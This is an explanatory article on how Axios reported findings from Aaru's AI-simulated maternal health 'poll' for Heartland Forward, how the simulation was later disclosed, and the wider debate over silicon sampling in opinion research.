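# The 2026 Axios maternal health story that cited an AI-simulated poll

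## What Axios published and where the finding came from

On 19 March 2026 the US news outlet Axios reported in its morning newsletter that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a New York start-up that predicts opinion and behaviour by computer simulation. AI programs standing in for Americans had produced the answers, and Aaru had questioned no real people. Heartland Forward, a nonprofit in Arkansas, had commissioned the study to accompany a maternal health campaign it launched the same day. Axios named Aaru without explaining what the company does, and only later added an editor's note. A guest essay in The New York Times on 6 April made the dispute widely known, so people often date the episode to April.

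### The people and organisations

Axios keeps its stories short, with bullet points under stock labels such as "Why it matters" and "Go deeper", and opens each newsletter with a word count. Mike Allen, an Axios co-founder, writes its morning newsletter, Axios AM. The 19 March edition had eight numbered items in 1,577 words, which Axios estimated would take six minutes to read. The items ranged from tickets for a cage fight on the White House lawn to a pop-up bar in Washington. The fifth was a short phone interview with Olivia Walton about maternal deaths. It has no byline of its own, but Axios's follow-up story of 31 March, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), identifies Allen as the interviewer.

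Heartland Forward is a think tank in Bentonville, Arkansas, Walmart's home town. Albergotti (2024) reported for the news site Semafor that the Walton family, which founded Walmart, also created the think tank. On the website for its campaign, *Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies America*, the organisation calls itself a "think-and-do tank" and says its mission is to speed up economic growth in the middle of the country and change how people talk about the region. Its Maternal and Child Health Center for Policy and Practice, set up in 2025, runs the campaign.

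Walton founded the centre and Ingeborg Investments, where she is chief executive. Her husband, Tom Walton, is a grandson of Walmart's founder, Sam Walton. According to the biography on Milken Institute's *Olivia Walton*, she was a business correspondent for NBC News and an anchor for Bloomberg Television before turning to investment and philanthropy. The same biography lists her as a member of Heartland Forward's board. Axios AM introduced her only as co-founder of the Heartland Summit, the think tank's annual gathering, so newsletter readers had to infer from her use of "ours" that the campaign was partly hers.

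Ned Koh, Cameron Fink and John Kessler founded Aaru in March 2024, when they were 19, 18 and 15; Kessler was too young to sit on the board (Roytburg, 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*). Aaru's *What we're doing here* argues that people "are poor predictors of their own behavior" and that simulating them often works better than asking them. The company mostly sells commercial research. On its home page, it offers to predict which product concept will catch on, how a price change will affect loyalty, or which spokesperson will calm a crisis.

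Aaru began with elections. Its model had Kamala Harris narrowly winning the presidency in 2024 (Mendoza, 2024, *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*). Republican strategists still use Aaru to put questions to simulated voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) explained this practice plainly, less than four weeks after the newsletter item had left that explanation out.

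Roytburg lists the accountancy firm EY, McDonald's, the drug maker Bayer and the film studio A24 among Aaru's clients and backers. In December 2025 Aaru raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion, although some investors bought in at a lower price and yearly recurring revenue was below $10 million. Leow (2026), in *US-based AI prediction 'unicorn' opens Singapore office to target regional customers*, reports that in October 2026 Aaru was opening an office in Singapore, its first outside New York.

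Heartland Forward had already hired Aaru in 2024 for a study of attitudes to AI. Its press release for that study described "AI-powered simulations" and gave a minimum of 500 respondents per state. Reporters picked this up at once. Gross wrote in the Nebraska Examiner that Aaru "uses news and social media to generate respondents", and Albergotti called the method "the bigger story than the survey itself". Heartland Forward later published a follow-on study across twenty states, and in a release on AI readiness it again introduced Aaru as a simulation company. So by March 2026 Heartland Forward knew that Aaru simulated its respondents, and reporters had already shown that one clause was enough to tell the public.

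### What a poll is, and what Aaru did instead

A poll measures opinion by questioning people chosen to represent a population. Heartland Forward has helped run such polls. It worked with the Walton Family Foundation and the polling company Gallup to interview nearly 1,500 people aged 13 to 28 about AI for a poll that appears in Gallup's *Preparing the Heartland for AI*. Each percentage in such a report is calculated from answers that people gave, perhaps adjusted to better match the population.

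Aaru's product replaces human respondents with simulated ones. It uses a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, which developers train on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Given the profile of, say, a 34-year-old woman in rural Tennessee with two children and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, the model can answer a survey question as she plausibly might. Silicon sampling means using many simulated respondents to estimate what a population would say, and Leow applies the term to Aaru's business model. Aaru adds data about demographics and behaviour to the profiles, and it does not disclose the details of its system.

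A figure of 52.6% from a silicon sample describes the behaviour of the simulation. Whether it also describes the public depends on how well the simulation matches people. Heartland Forward still called the result a poll, and the output looks just like a poll's, with percentages, breakdowns by region and race, and gaps between men and women.

### One result, from the topline sheet to the newsletter

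The trust finding comes from Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a topline sheet, which is a short document in which a sponsor lists a study's headline results. The sheet lists trust in physicians at 52.6% and trust in nurses at 52.1%. These figures appear under the heading "Trust rests on clinical expertise and local channels", and the accompanying text describes physicians and nurses as "the messengers trusted by majorities in every audience".

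Campaigners use "messenger" to mean a person or group who delivers a message to the public, and they test messengers to decide whom to put in an advertisement or on a platform. The figures therefore concern who would be believed when speaking about maternal health. Each figure is only slightly more than half of the simulated respondents, and the sheet has no separate figures for the "every audience" part of the claim. It also doesn't include the wording of the question, so it is unclear whether the simulated respondents picked names from a list or rated each kind of messenger in turn.

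The same sheet has the fullest account of the method in Heartland Forward's March material. In a note about Aaru, Heartland Forward writes that the company works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". A careful reader will understand that these individuals are artificial, but the surrounding lines make this harder to see. Heartland Forward describes traditional polling as sampling "a small dataset" and then writes that Aaru expands "that dataset dramatically", which could make a reader think that Aaru started with real interviews and added to them. The note is also headed "About Aaru & this poll", and Heartland Forward did not write anywhere in it that nobody had been asked anything.

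Trust was a small part of the study. The headline result was that 88% of respondents viewed maternal mortality as a serious problem, but only 43.6% knew that the US rate is higher than in comparable countries. More federal funding was supported by 78.8%, longer Medicaid coverage after a birth by 75.7%, and paid maternity leave from employers by 79.2%. Among Black respondents, 51.1% were extremely concerned about maternal mortality, compared with 28.8% of white respondents. The share who were extremely concerned was 14.9 percentage points higher among women than among men.

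According to the sheet, nearly 60% of respondents also "report" that they or someone close to them has had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, and in rural areas the share is 67.7%. The word "respondent" is odd here, because a simulated respondent has no such experience to report. The 60% can only be an estimate of how many Americans would report one, but Heartland Forward presented it as people's own accounts.

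The press release of 19 March left out the numbers for the trust result. Heartland Forward (2026) merged physicians and nurses into "health care professionals" and called them "the only messenger type trusted by majorities everywhere". This claim is stronger than the sheet's in one respect, because "only" implies that Aaru had tested other messengers and that each fell short somewhere. The release also reported that two-thirds prefer state-based initiatives on maternal health, a finding absent from the sheet. Heartland Forward put both findings under the phrase "Trust demands local, clinical messengers", which began to blur the distinction between a result about doctors and nurses and one about levels of government.

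Heartland Forward disclosed near the bottom of the release that Aaru had used a "large-scale simulation-based polling methodology". The disclosure is in a paragraph headed "About the Research", which follows the findings and the quotations from Walton and from Angie Cooper, Heartland Forward's president. A copy stored on the day of publication, Heartland Forward's *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), has the same words, so the disclosure was not added later.

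The words that follow, however, suggest a survey of real people. They describe the methodology as "surveying general-population adults", with "targeted oversamples" in nine Southern states. In a poll, an oversample means interviewing extra people from a group that would otherwise be too small to analyse. In a simulation, it can only mean generating extra simulated respondents, which costs very little and adds no new testimony from the South. A journalist who knows polling would take "surveying", "adults" and "oversamples" as signs of fieldwork, and might well read "simulation-based" as a technical refinement of it.

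Elsewhere in the release, the sheet's "nearly 60% of respondents" with experience of complications became "nearly 60% of Americans", and Heartland Forward concluded from this that the crisis "touches communities nationwide". On the sheet, the three policies have strong support in "all 15 geographies tested". In the release, the fifteen groups are "audience segments", which Heartland Forward defined by race, gender, insurance status and education as well as by geography. These descriptions cannot both be right, so the claim of majorities "everywhere" might mean fifteen places, or a handful of places plus some demographic groups. Heartland Forward's web page introducing the results, *Maternal Health Poll Key Findings*, calls the study "a new national poll" and does not mention simulation.

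The relevant passage in the Axios (2026) newsletter is one bullet point. It opens with "New findings by Aaru" and reports that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses", followed by a quotation: "Credibility rests on clinical expertise delivered through state-level channels."

The most obvious omission is that the findings came from a simulation. Few readers of a general newsletter would have heard of Aaru, and nothing in the item distinguishes it from a university department or a polling company. Axios did not use the word "poll", and "findings" is a neutral term. But the item directly above was a chart of President Trump's approval rating, which stood at 40% according to data from Nate Silver, an analyst known for averaging polls. Nothing told readers that item four showed real public opinion and item five showed simulated opinion.

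Axios also attributed the findings to Aaru alone. It named Heartland Forward just above as the organisation launching the initiative, but not as the poll's sponsor. A reader could easily have taken the findings for independent research that happened to support Walton's case, when Walton's own side had commissioned them.

Axios's third change altered the finding itself by turning a result about public persuasion into one about patients' relationships with their own clinicians. Neither the topline sheet nor the press release mentions anyone's own doctor. A person can easily trust physicians as messengers on maternal health without trusting the physician they see, or the reverse. A woman may have complete confidence in the obstetrician who delivered her children and still ignore a doctor in a public health advertisement, and someone who respects the profession may have no regular doctor.

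Axios left out the percentages, which made the change harder to spot because "a majority" sounds reassuring. If it had printed 52.6% next to the words "their own doctors", an attentive reader might have wondered why nearly half the country did not trust the doctors they go to.

| Document | Whom people trust | Size of the majority | Account of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland Forward, topline sheet | Physicians and nurses, as messengers | 52.6% and 52.1% | A note on "simulating thousands of individuals" |
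| Heartland Forward, press release | Health care professionals, as a type of messenger | "Majorities everywhere" | "Simulation-based polling methodology", near the end |
| Axios, newsletter | People's own doctors and nurses | "A majority" | None |

Axios put the sentence about clinical expertise in quotation marks without naming a speaker or a document. Its position after a colon suggests that it comes from Aaru's findings. The item ends by pointing readers to "Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies America", which is also the title of the campaign's main policy paper. Heartland Forward's *Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies America* (2026), the Call to Action, contains neither the quotation nor any reference to Aaru or its study. Where the paper cites public opinion, on paid family leave, it relies on a 2024 publication by Navigator Research.

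The sentence is not in the press release or on the topline sheet either. The closest match is the sheet's heading, "Trust rests on clinical expertise and local channels", which has the same structure and shares the words "rests on clinical expertise". Perhaps Axios had a draft or a longer report in which the heading was worded differently. The difference matters because "local channels" could mean a clinic, a church or a county health office, while "state-level channels" suggests governors and state agencies, the people the campaign most wanted to reach.

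By the end of the month, Aaru's name was gone too. Axios reported in a 31 March story about Arkansas that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue and that more than two-thirds support federal funding, Medicaid expansion and paid leave. It credited the first figure to the nonprofit and the second to "Heartland's data". Unlike the newsletter, the story identified who was behind the numbers, but it omitted the one name that could have led readers to the simulation.

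### Why Heartland Forward wanted these findings

The campaign's goal is to halve US maternal mortality in five years. Heartland Forward's Call to Action proposes to do this through better prenatal care, stronger support after birth and changes in how insurers and employers pay for both. States control much of this because they set Medicaid rules and decide what midwives may do. The paper describes state and local policy as the place "where reform scales first".

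A campaign of that kind has to persuade governors and legislators that their voters support its policies, and the study reported such support. Two of the three policies featured in the headline results, longer Medicaid coverage after birth and paid leave, are recommendations in the Call to Action. The claim that support never fell below two-thirds in any of the places tested was useful in states where these policies are politically difficult. Arkansas, the clearest case, was the only state that had not extended Medicaid coverage after birth from 60 days to a year, as Axios noted on 31 March, and one Republican legislator there hoped to bring a bill back in 2027. In the press release, Heartland Forward put its policy results under the heading "A Clear National Mandate", and Cooper said the public was "ready for action".

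The Call to Action asks for a good deal from Washington, including a declaration of a national maternal health emergency, and nearly four in five simulated respondents had backed more federal money. Yet Walton presented the plan as a state effort. She told Axios that a national one "would be less well received", and described hers as an attempt to "leverage trusted stakeholders". In the longer web version of the interview, Axios' *Olivia Walton*, she said she wanted the federal government mainly to name maternal health as a priority, because then "all governors pay attention". The simulated respondents also trusted clinicians and wanted the work to go through the states. Axios placed this finding directly before her remark about a national effort, where it served as evidence for her strategy.

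Advocacy groups routinely commission opinion research and publish it on launch day because a percentage gives reporters something new to write about. The Waltons' commitment to the cause went beyond publicity, and in September they pledged $100 million to the campaign over five years (DeMillo, 2026, *Olivia and Tom Walton pledge $100M for national campaign*). The campaign also kept commissioning research. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported in July that nearly eight in ten voters would be more likely to support a candidate who champions maternal health reform, and this time Axios named the sponsor.

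## How the simulation came to be disclosed

Sometime between 19 March and 6 April 2026, Axios disclosed the simulation on its website. It added five words to one sentence of the Walton interview and put an editor's note at the end. The change is hard to date more exactly because the note was undated and the first critic to write about the story did not mention it.

That critic was the data journalist G. Elliott Morris, who wrote *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) for FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls. The episode reached a much larger audience through *It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling* (2026), a New York Times guest essay by Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht. Weatherby directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, and Recht teaches engineering and computer science at Berkeley.

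| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Heartland Forward launches its campaign; Axios publishes the Walton interview by email and on its website |
| The following week | Morris objects on FiftyPlusOne |
| 31 March | Axios uses the study's 88% figure in an Arkansas story, without naming Aaru |
| By 6 April | Axios amends the web version of the interview and adds the editor's note |
| 6 April | The New York Times publishes Weatherby and Recht's essay |
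| 13 May | Heartland Forward sponsors an Axios lunch on maternal mortality |
| 15 May | Axios discloses the sponsorship |
| 31 July | Axios reports a poll of 1,001 registered voters for the same campaign, with details of the method |

### One interview, two versions

Subscribers to Axios AM got a short version of the interview by email, and the website had a longer one with more of Walton's remarks. In the newsletter, the sentence about trust begins "New findings by Aaru show". On the website it now begins "New findings by Aaru, an AI simulation research firm, for Heartland Forward show". The rest of the sentence is the same in both versions, including the unattributed quotation about "state-level channels".

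Axios said in a one-sentence editor's note that it had changed the story "to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm". That accounts for the five-word description of Aaru, but not for the words "for Heartland Forward", which credit the sponsor and are missing from the newsletter. Axios may have added the credit at the same time, but it seems more likely that the web version had it from the start, because that version generally gave more detail about affiliations. It introduced Walton as the founder of Heartland Forward's maternal health centre, while the newsletter mentioned only her link to the Heartland Summit. If so, only web readers were told on 19 March whom Aaru was working for.

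Axios did not write in the note that Aaru had questioned no one. Readers have to infer this from the word "simulation", and could easily think, for instance, that Aaru interviews people and then runs simulations on their answers. The sentence with the new description still has "a majority of people" as its subject. Axios also did not print the old wording or a date, so someone opening the story in May could not tell whether it had gone unlabelled for an hour or two weeks.

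Two months later, Axios added a more informative note to another story about maternal deaths, *Health care's solvable problem*. The story had reported that a network of hospitals cut severe complications in newborns by almost 60%. The note gives both the wrong figure and the right one, almost 20%, and explains that a federal health official had corrected the remark. However, a wrong number is easier to correct in one line than a wrong impression of where a number came from.

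The newsletter version of the Walton interview is also on the Axios website, and Axios seems not to have changed it. A copy stored in August has the original sentence and no note. The newsletter in which Axios (2026) first ran the May story also has the 60% figure and no note. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that Axios corrects the web story and leaves the newsletter page as a record of the email it sent. That is a defensible way to keep an archive, but people who read about Aaru in their inbox on 19 March would have learned of the simulation only if they later went back to the interview on the website.

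### Who noticed first

Morris's post is the earliest published objection found so far. It begins "Last week, Axios reported", so it was published the week after the story. Morris dated another document in the post to "Monday, March 21, 2026", but 21 March was a Saturday, so that date doesn't help establish the exact day.

Morris found the simulation by reading to the bottom of Heartland Forward's results, where the note about Aaru appears. Weatherby and Recht write in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, an excerpt from their essay, that "clicking through the links" was enough to reveal that the poll was a computer simulation. The information was a click or two away from the Axios story on the day it appeared, so any reader could have found it without a leak or inside knowledge of Aaru.

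Morris's account in FiftyPlusOne is wrong, or at least misleading, on one detail. Right after writing that Axios had reported on the survey, Morris gives two of its results, the 88% who see maternal mortality as a serious problem and the 43.6% who know how the US compares. Neither figure is in the newsletter or the amended web story. Morris was evidently quoting Heartland Forward's topline sheet, which has identical wording. Axios could in theory have printed the figures at first and then cut them, but the editor's note mentions no such cut, and Weatherby and Recht describe only the finding about doctors and nurses.

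Morris also wrote that the Axios write-up "looks like any other poll release". That description fits the topline sheet, but the Axios story was an interview with one bullet point of findings, so he made it sound like a fuller report of the study than it was. His objection doesn't depend on this mistake, because the trust finding came from the same simulation.

In the post, Morris announced that FiftyPlusOne, which collects and averages polls, would exclude any that included AI-generated respondents, on the grounds that a poll has to ask people something. Heartland Forward's maternal health study, whose respondents were all simulated, was one of two examples from those weeks. The other came from the Public Sentiment Institute. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, it had added 114 simulated respondents to 373 real ones, so nearly a quarter of its sample was simulated.

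### When Axios added the note

Axios had published its editor's note by 6 April, when the Times ran Weatherby and Recht's essay, which mentions "a subsequent editor's note and clarification by Axios". The note probably appeared some days earlier, since the Times would have needed time to edit the essay.

There is also some evidence that Axios issued the correction in March. In *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, an April article for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann quoted the note and wrote that Axios had issued its correction "last month". He may have seen when the page changed, or he may have assumed that the correction came soon after the story, which was published in March. He also wrote that Axios "was forced" to issue the correction, but didn't say who forced it.

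Morris does not mention the note, but that is only weak evidence that Axios had not yet added it. Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of the polling analyst Nate Silver, did not mention the note either when it covered the episode on 11 April, at least five days after the note went up. It complained that Axios had reported the finding without mentioning that the "people" in the sentence were AI models, which, taken literally, was still true of the amended story.

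Axios added the note by 6 April, most likely in the second half of March. Morris's post could have prompted it, but so could a reader's email, a call from Weatherby and Recht while they were preparing their essay, or somebody at Axios or Heartland Forward. None of these writers says who alerted Axios.

Weatherby and Recht's phrase "editor's note and clarification" could mean that Axios published a second statement, and the natural place for one would have been the newsletter. Axios printed nothing about Aaru in the next morning's edition or in that afternoon's newsletter, Axios PM (Axios, 2026). The morning editions of 22 March and 24 to 29 March have no clarification either.

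Axios was actively covering AI at the time. It led the 24 March edition with a column, co-written by Mike Allen, about the widening gap between experienced users of AI and newcomers. Two days later it reported from its own AI summit in Washington, where speakers discussed jobs, child safety and shared values for the industry.

A clarification could still have run on 21, 23, 30 or 31 March, or in the first days of April. But "editor's note and clarification" may simply refer to the two changes Axios made to the web page, which were a note at the end and a description of Aaru in the text.

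### The same study, still unlabelled

On 31 March Axios published its Northwest Arkansas story about the campaign, which used more of the study than the Walton interview had. The 88% figure first appears in Axios's coverage here, too late to have been Morris's source. The story mentions neither Aaru nor the simulation. It also quotes what Walton had told Allen about the dangers of childbirth, so its reporter had material from the earlier interview. If Tangermann's dating is right, by the end of that day Axios had labelled Aaru as a simulation firm on one page while presenting the same study's results as ordinary research on another. The Arkansas story has no editor's note.

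Axios also described the policies more broadly than the sheet did. It reported that more than two-thirds support "Medicaid expansion" and "paid family leave", but the simulated respondents had backed longer Medicaid coverage for women who have just given birth and maternity leave paid by employers. In American politics, "Medicaid expansion" usually means opening the programme to more adults on low incomes, which is a far bigger and more divisive step.

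The "two-thirds" figure is Heartland Forward's minimum for support in the least supportive places tested. National support was above 75% for all three policies, so Axios understated it. Axios also made two of the policies sound broader than they were.

The topline sheet also has a result covering Arkansas, which Axios did not use. About one in four simulated respondents in Tennessee, Kentucky and Arkansas rated maternal mortality "extremely serious", compared with more than two in five in the Northeast and on the West Coast. Axios instead wrote that awareness was lowest "in the communities most affected", which resembles the sheet's finding about rural areas. That claim also came from the simulation, though to an Arkansas reader it would have sounded like a report about their neighbours.

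### The dispute spreads, and the figures disappear

After the Times essay, the argument shifted from Axios to silicon sampling in general. On 12 May, Pew Research Center, a major US survey organisation, published a question-and-answer piece on the practice that linked to the essay. In it, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods and innovation, said that Pew does not use AI in place of respondents: "We only interview real people."

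Axios kept covering the campaign in May, but without the simulated findings. *Bipartisan panel highlights maternal health needs*, its report on a Mother's Day television panel, cites Walton's estimate that poor maternal health costs about $165 billion a year and contains no opinion figures. The story about the hospital network relies on official death counts. It is impossible to tell whether Axios had become wary of Aaru's numbers or simply had no use for them in those stories.

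The second story included a different disclosure, about sponsorship. Axios (2026) held a Future of Health event in Washington on 13 May, and on the day of its health summit it also hosted a small lunch to discuss maternal mortality. It then published ideas from people including Angie Cooper, Heartland Forward's president, and Walmart's chief medical officer. In its 15 May newsletter, Axios disclosed in parentheses that Heartland Forward had sponsored the event, and the reporter added that this "had nothing to do with me writing about this". The web version has the same disclosure, with "lunch" instead of "event".

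The sponsorship matters because Heartland Forward was a subject of Axios's reporting and, by May, also a source of money for it. There is no evidence that the two had a similar arrangement in March, though the question is reasonable because Axios gave the campaign a friendly interview on launch day and repeated its commissioned findings. The lunch took place almost eight weeks after that interview, and neither version of the May disclosure gives the date Heartland Forward agreed to sponsor it. The reporter's assurance covers only the May article. Haste and an unfamiliar company name are enough to explain the March omission without any payment.

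### A poll of people for the same campaign

On 31 July Axios reported on new opinion research from Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies America. This time the campaign had used KAConsulting, the firm of Kellyanne Conway, who managed Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, and the firm had questioned real people. Axios ended the story with a paragraph describing a "mixed-mode" national survey (one that reaches people in more than one way, such as by phone and online) of 1,001 registered voters, conducted from 12 to 16 July. It gave the margin of error as plus or minus 3 percentage points. This margin covers sampling error, the difference between a poll's figure and the population's that arises because only some people were asked.

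Axios also explained how the questioning had worked. At first, 77% of voters said that maternal health in America needed to improve. The pollsters then gave them information, including the number of deaths per 100,000 births and the fact that most are considered preventable, and the share rose to 86%. Among Republican women it rose by 21 points. These details let readers judge whether the poll was testing messages as much as measuring opinion, and whether it is suspicious that 13 of the 15 proposals tested won the support of at least 80% of voters. A sponsor can choose favourable questions even when the people interviewed are real.

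Axios was already printing such details in March. On 19 March, the day of the Walton interview, it also published a survey about weight-loss drugs that it had carried out with the polling company Ipsos. *Thursday's health stories* (Axios, 2026) lists the two pieces one after the other and gives the survey's sample of 1,225 adults, its dates, the panel Ipsos drew them from and the margin of error of 2.9 points. Axios would be expected to take some extra care with a survey that carried its own name. The July story is a fairer comparison because its research came from outside Axios and from the same campaign.

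Axios is less careful in its newsletters, even with polls of people. In the 24 March edition, it cited an NBC News poll in which 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, without giving the sample size or margin of error. On 29 March it did the same with a survey by M Booth, a communications agency, about the country's 250th anniversary. A regular reader of Axios AM would therefore have seen nothing odd in a finding reported without a sample size. The missing details stand out more in the web version, which had room for them.

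If Axios had looked for those details in March, it would not have found them on Heartland Forward's topline sheet. The sheet gives no dates and puts the number of respondents only at "thousands of individuals". Heartland Forward could not have given a meaningful margin of sampling error, because Aaru had not drawn a sample of people. Anyone trying to write the usual paragraph on method would have learned that the poll was simulated as soon as they tried to fill in the first missing detail.

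Axios's July story did not mention that the campaign had launched four months earlier with findings from a simulation. It also included nothing from the new KAConsulting poll about trust in doctors or nurses, so the reported results can't be used to check the figure in the Walton interview.

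## The case for simulated respondents

Silicon sampling gives clients survey-style percentages within minutes, for a small fraction of what a poll costs. Its advocates differ in how much they claim for it. Aaru claims on its home page to be "more accurate than any survey or traditional research". Ben Warner, who co-founded the British start-up Electric Twin, argues only that simulation is a useful tool for different jobs.

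### From a profile to a percentage

The simplest kind of simulated poll needs only a large language model and a list of people to imitate. The survey company Verasight describes an example in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* It wrote a paragraph listing the demographic traits and party identity of each of 1,500 people who had answered its survey, then asked GPT-4o-mini to predict that person's answers to three questions. Verasight used real people's profiles to compare the predictions with their answers. A company without such a survey can make up profiles, using official statistics to get the right mix of ages, incomes and places.

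The person building a simulation might invent Dana, a mother in rural Tennessee who works part-time in a shop, and write these facts into an instruction telling the model to answer as she would. The builder may add things Dana would probably have read or heard lately, such as a local news report about a hospital closing its maternity ward. The builder then asks a question, such as "Whom would you trust for information about maternal health?", with a list of answers that includes physicians, nurses, ministers and state officials.

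The model might tick physicians and nurses on one run and only nurses on the next, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The profile doesn't record whether Dana trusts doctors, so the model fills that gap with patterns from its training text, which includes writing by and about people like her. The news report the builder chose to include could also change the answer.

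The builder repeats this for thousands of profiles and adds up the answers, weighting them if the mix of profiles doesn't match the population. Suppose 300 of 1,000 simulated respondents are rural, but the true share is 20%, and 45% of the rural respondents and 55% of the others trust physicians. The unweighted total is 52%. Reducing the rural share to 20% by weighting raises it to 53%. Pollsters weight real answers in the same way.

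Small decisions about how to build a silicon sample can make a large difference. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of building one and found that they varied substantially in how well they ranked participants and matched the spread of human answers. More detailed profiles don't necessarily help. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested simulated copies of real people, each built from the person's answers to more than 500 questions. The copies were no more accurate than ones built from demographics alone, although they were better at predicting which people would score higher than others.

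### What Aaru has disclosed about its system

In 2024 Aaru's founders described a similar method with more elaborate profiles. Albergotti reported that Aaru used census data to recreate voting districts and gave each simulated voter hundreds of traits, including aspirations and family relationships. The simulated voters also took in news from the internet. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, many of them immediately switched to supporting him, and many switched back within hours as more information about the gunman emerged.

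By 2026 Aaru was instead stressing its own models and data. Co-founder Ned Koh told Le (2026), in *What if AI knew you better than you*, that the company builds its own models, trained on vote counts, click-through rates and sales, instead of using ChatGPT or Claude. He said the sources for its profiles include anonymised credit card histories, health data and voter files. Aaru buys some of this data and gets some from businesses in exchange for simulations.

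Aaru's fullest account is *How a simulation works*, a web page that was online by July 2026. Much of it concerns how traits go together. A simulated population could have the right numbers of women, 32-year-olds and people out of paid work, but still have the wrong ages for women who left work to care for children. Aaru's system therefore learns which combinations of traits occur in the data, then uses what it has learned to generate complete profiles. It can produce as many profiles as a client wants, and the page's example has three groups of 10,000.

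Aaru then trains the system at two levels, comparing its predictions with the effects of traits on individual responses and with totals for the population. Using both checks helps catch plausible individuals whose responses add up to the wrong totals, as well as correct totals built from individuals who make no sense. Aaru also holds back some evidence during development to test the finished system. The company does not claim to predict what any one person will do, and Koh told Roytburg that simulations of Trump and Jerome Powell had failed despite decades of their public statements.

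Koh also told Le, "We never look at what people say." That seems unlikely to be entirely true, because official figures on work and caregiving mostly come from people answering questions, and Koh's own list of sources includes academic studies.

Aaru keeps its models' architecture, its method for reducing partisan bias, and much of its data private. Koh said that Aaru builds its own models, but they could still have started from another company's language model. Heartland Forward and Aaru have not published which version of the system produced the maternal health study, or what the simulated respondents had "read" before they answered. The July description may not apply to the study, which was released in March.

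### Fatigue, interviewers and bias

Heartland Forward claims on the topline sheet that Aaru's approach offers "broader reach" and is free of "bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects". Fatigue is a real problem in polls, since people near the end of a long questionnaire may tick anything to finish. Interviewers affect answers too. Someone who distrusts nurses may not want to admit it to an interviewer on the phone. A simulated respondent doesn't get tired, and no interviewer is there to influence its answers.

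An online poll of real people has no interviewer either, though. Simulated respondents can also have a similar problem. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models' answers shift with the wording of a question and lean towards what is socially desirable. A model could overstate trust in nurses because approving of nurses is the respectable answer in the text it learned from.

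Removing the interviewer does not show that a simulated poll is free from bias in general. A model can still have biases from its training data, and a builder can add more when making the profiles. Aaru itself writes in *How a simulation works* that "coverage gaps, irregular updates, and bias remain part of the model's limits", which is sensible but contradicts the topline sheet.

Roytburg asked Koh about inherited bias, citing a Cornell-led study in which language models produced "flattened" portraits of marginalised groups, closer to how outsiders see these groups than to how they see themselves. Koh replied that competitors import bias by training on surveys, and that the behavioural data Aaru trains on is more objective. But records of behaviour also leave people out. People who avoid doctors appear little in health data, and representing them accurately is especially important in a study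 of trust in doctors.

The claim of broader reach has a similar weakness. Aaru names policymakers, wealthy households and users of weight-loss drugs as groups that are hard to observe, and says its training lets it represent them anyway. Generating a policymaker costs no more than generating Dana. But if there is little data on how policymakers behave, Aaru has little to build the profile from or check it against.

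### Speed, cost and better answers than people give

In 2024, a typical Aaru study used about 5,000 simulated respondents, took 30 to 90 seconds, and cost less than a tenth as much as a survey of people. After that year's election, Cameron Fink, another of the founders, told Semafor that Aaru was faster and cheaper than traditional polling, "and still more accurate" (full remark in Mendoza). Silver Bulletin accepts the claims about speed and cost but not the one about accuracy.

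A simulation is also easy to repeat. Aaru offers to rerun a population within 24 hours of an event such as a tariff announcement. Clients can also ask simulated respondents for their reasons. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) quotes a simulated divorced woman in a Colorado suburb who had moved from Trump to Harris over online privacy. Such an explanation might suggest a message worth testing, but it is generated text and not a real voter's account of why she changed her mind.

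Koh's main evidence that people predict their own behaviour poorly is an EY survey of 3,600 wealthy investors in about 30 countries. In it, 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh puts the real figure at 20% to 30%. Aaru, working from the questions and the respondents' profiles without seeing the answers, got roughly 40%. Aaru attributes the survey's error partly to people saying yes out of politeness because the questions came from wealth managers. EY's study took six months. Koh told Le that Aaru's took four and a half minutes, although the time given on Aaru's website is a day.

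Silver Bulletin is wary of the EY result because Aaru did not make a prediction ahead of time. Even if the result is sound, it concerns behavior that the client can later count, namely whether heirs keep the wealth manager or leave. Trust in physicians as messengers can't be counted that way. Whether people follow medical advice is some evidence of trust, but the usual way to find out whom people trust is to ask them. So Aaru's best argument for preferring a simulation to a survey does not apply to the finding that Axios published.

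### Polls that hardly anyone answers

Advocates also point out that polls have serious problems. In RealClearMarkets' *For Investors Trying to Price Risk, AI Polling Is Long Overdue*, the risk manager Aaron Brown writes that response rates for telephone polls have fallen from around 35% in the 1990s to roughly 6%. Pollsters then weight the few people who answer to resemble the many who don't, and Brown calls the result "a model masquerading as measurement". Chua argues more gently that simulated respondents always answer, and that because they cost less, they need only match polls on accuracy to be the better choice.

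A low response rate biases a poll when the people who refuse would have answered differently from those who agree. This sometimes happens, and weighting can't always correct it. That is a reason to treat polls with caution, but it doesn't show that simulations are more accurate. A simulation trained on polls or checked against them can reproduce their errors.

Michael Muthukrishna and Warner gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in the UK through seven online services, and voting intention differed by as much as 20 percentage points between services. On most questions, the results from Electric Twin's simulated respondents fell within the range of the human results. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, notes that Electric Twin paid for the research and that both authors hold shares in the company.

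The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a range that wide is easy to land within. Weighting also removed more than 80% of the differences between the services, so most of the disagreement came from who took part and could be corrected.

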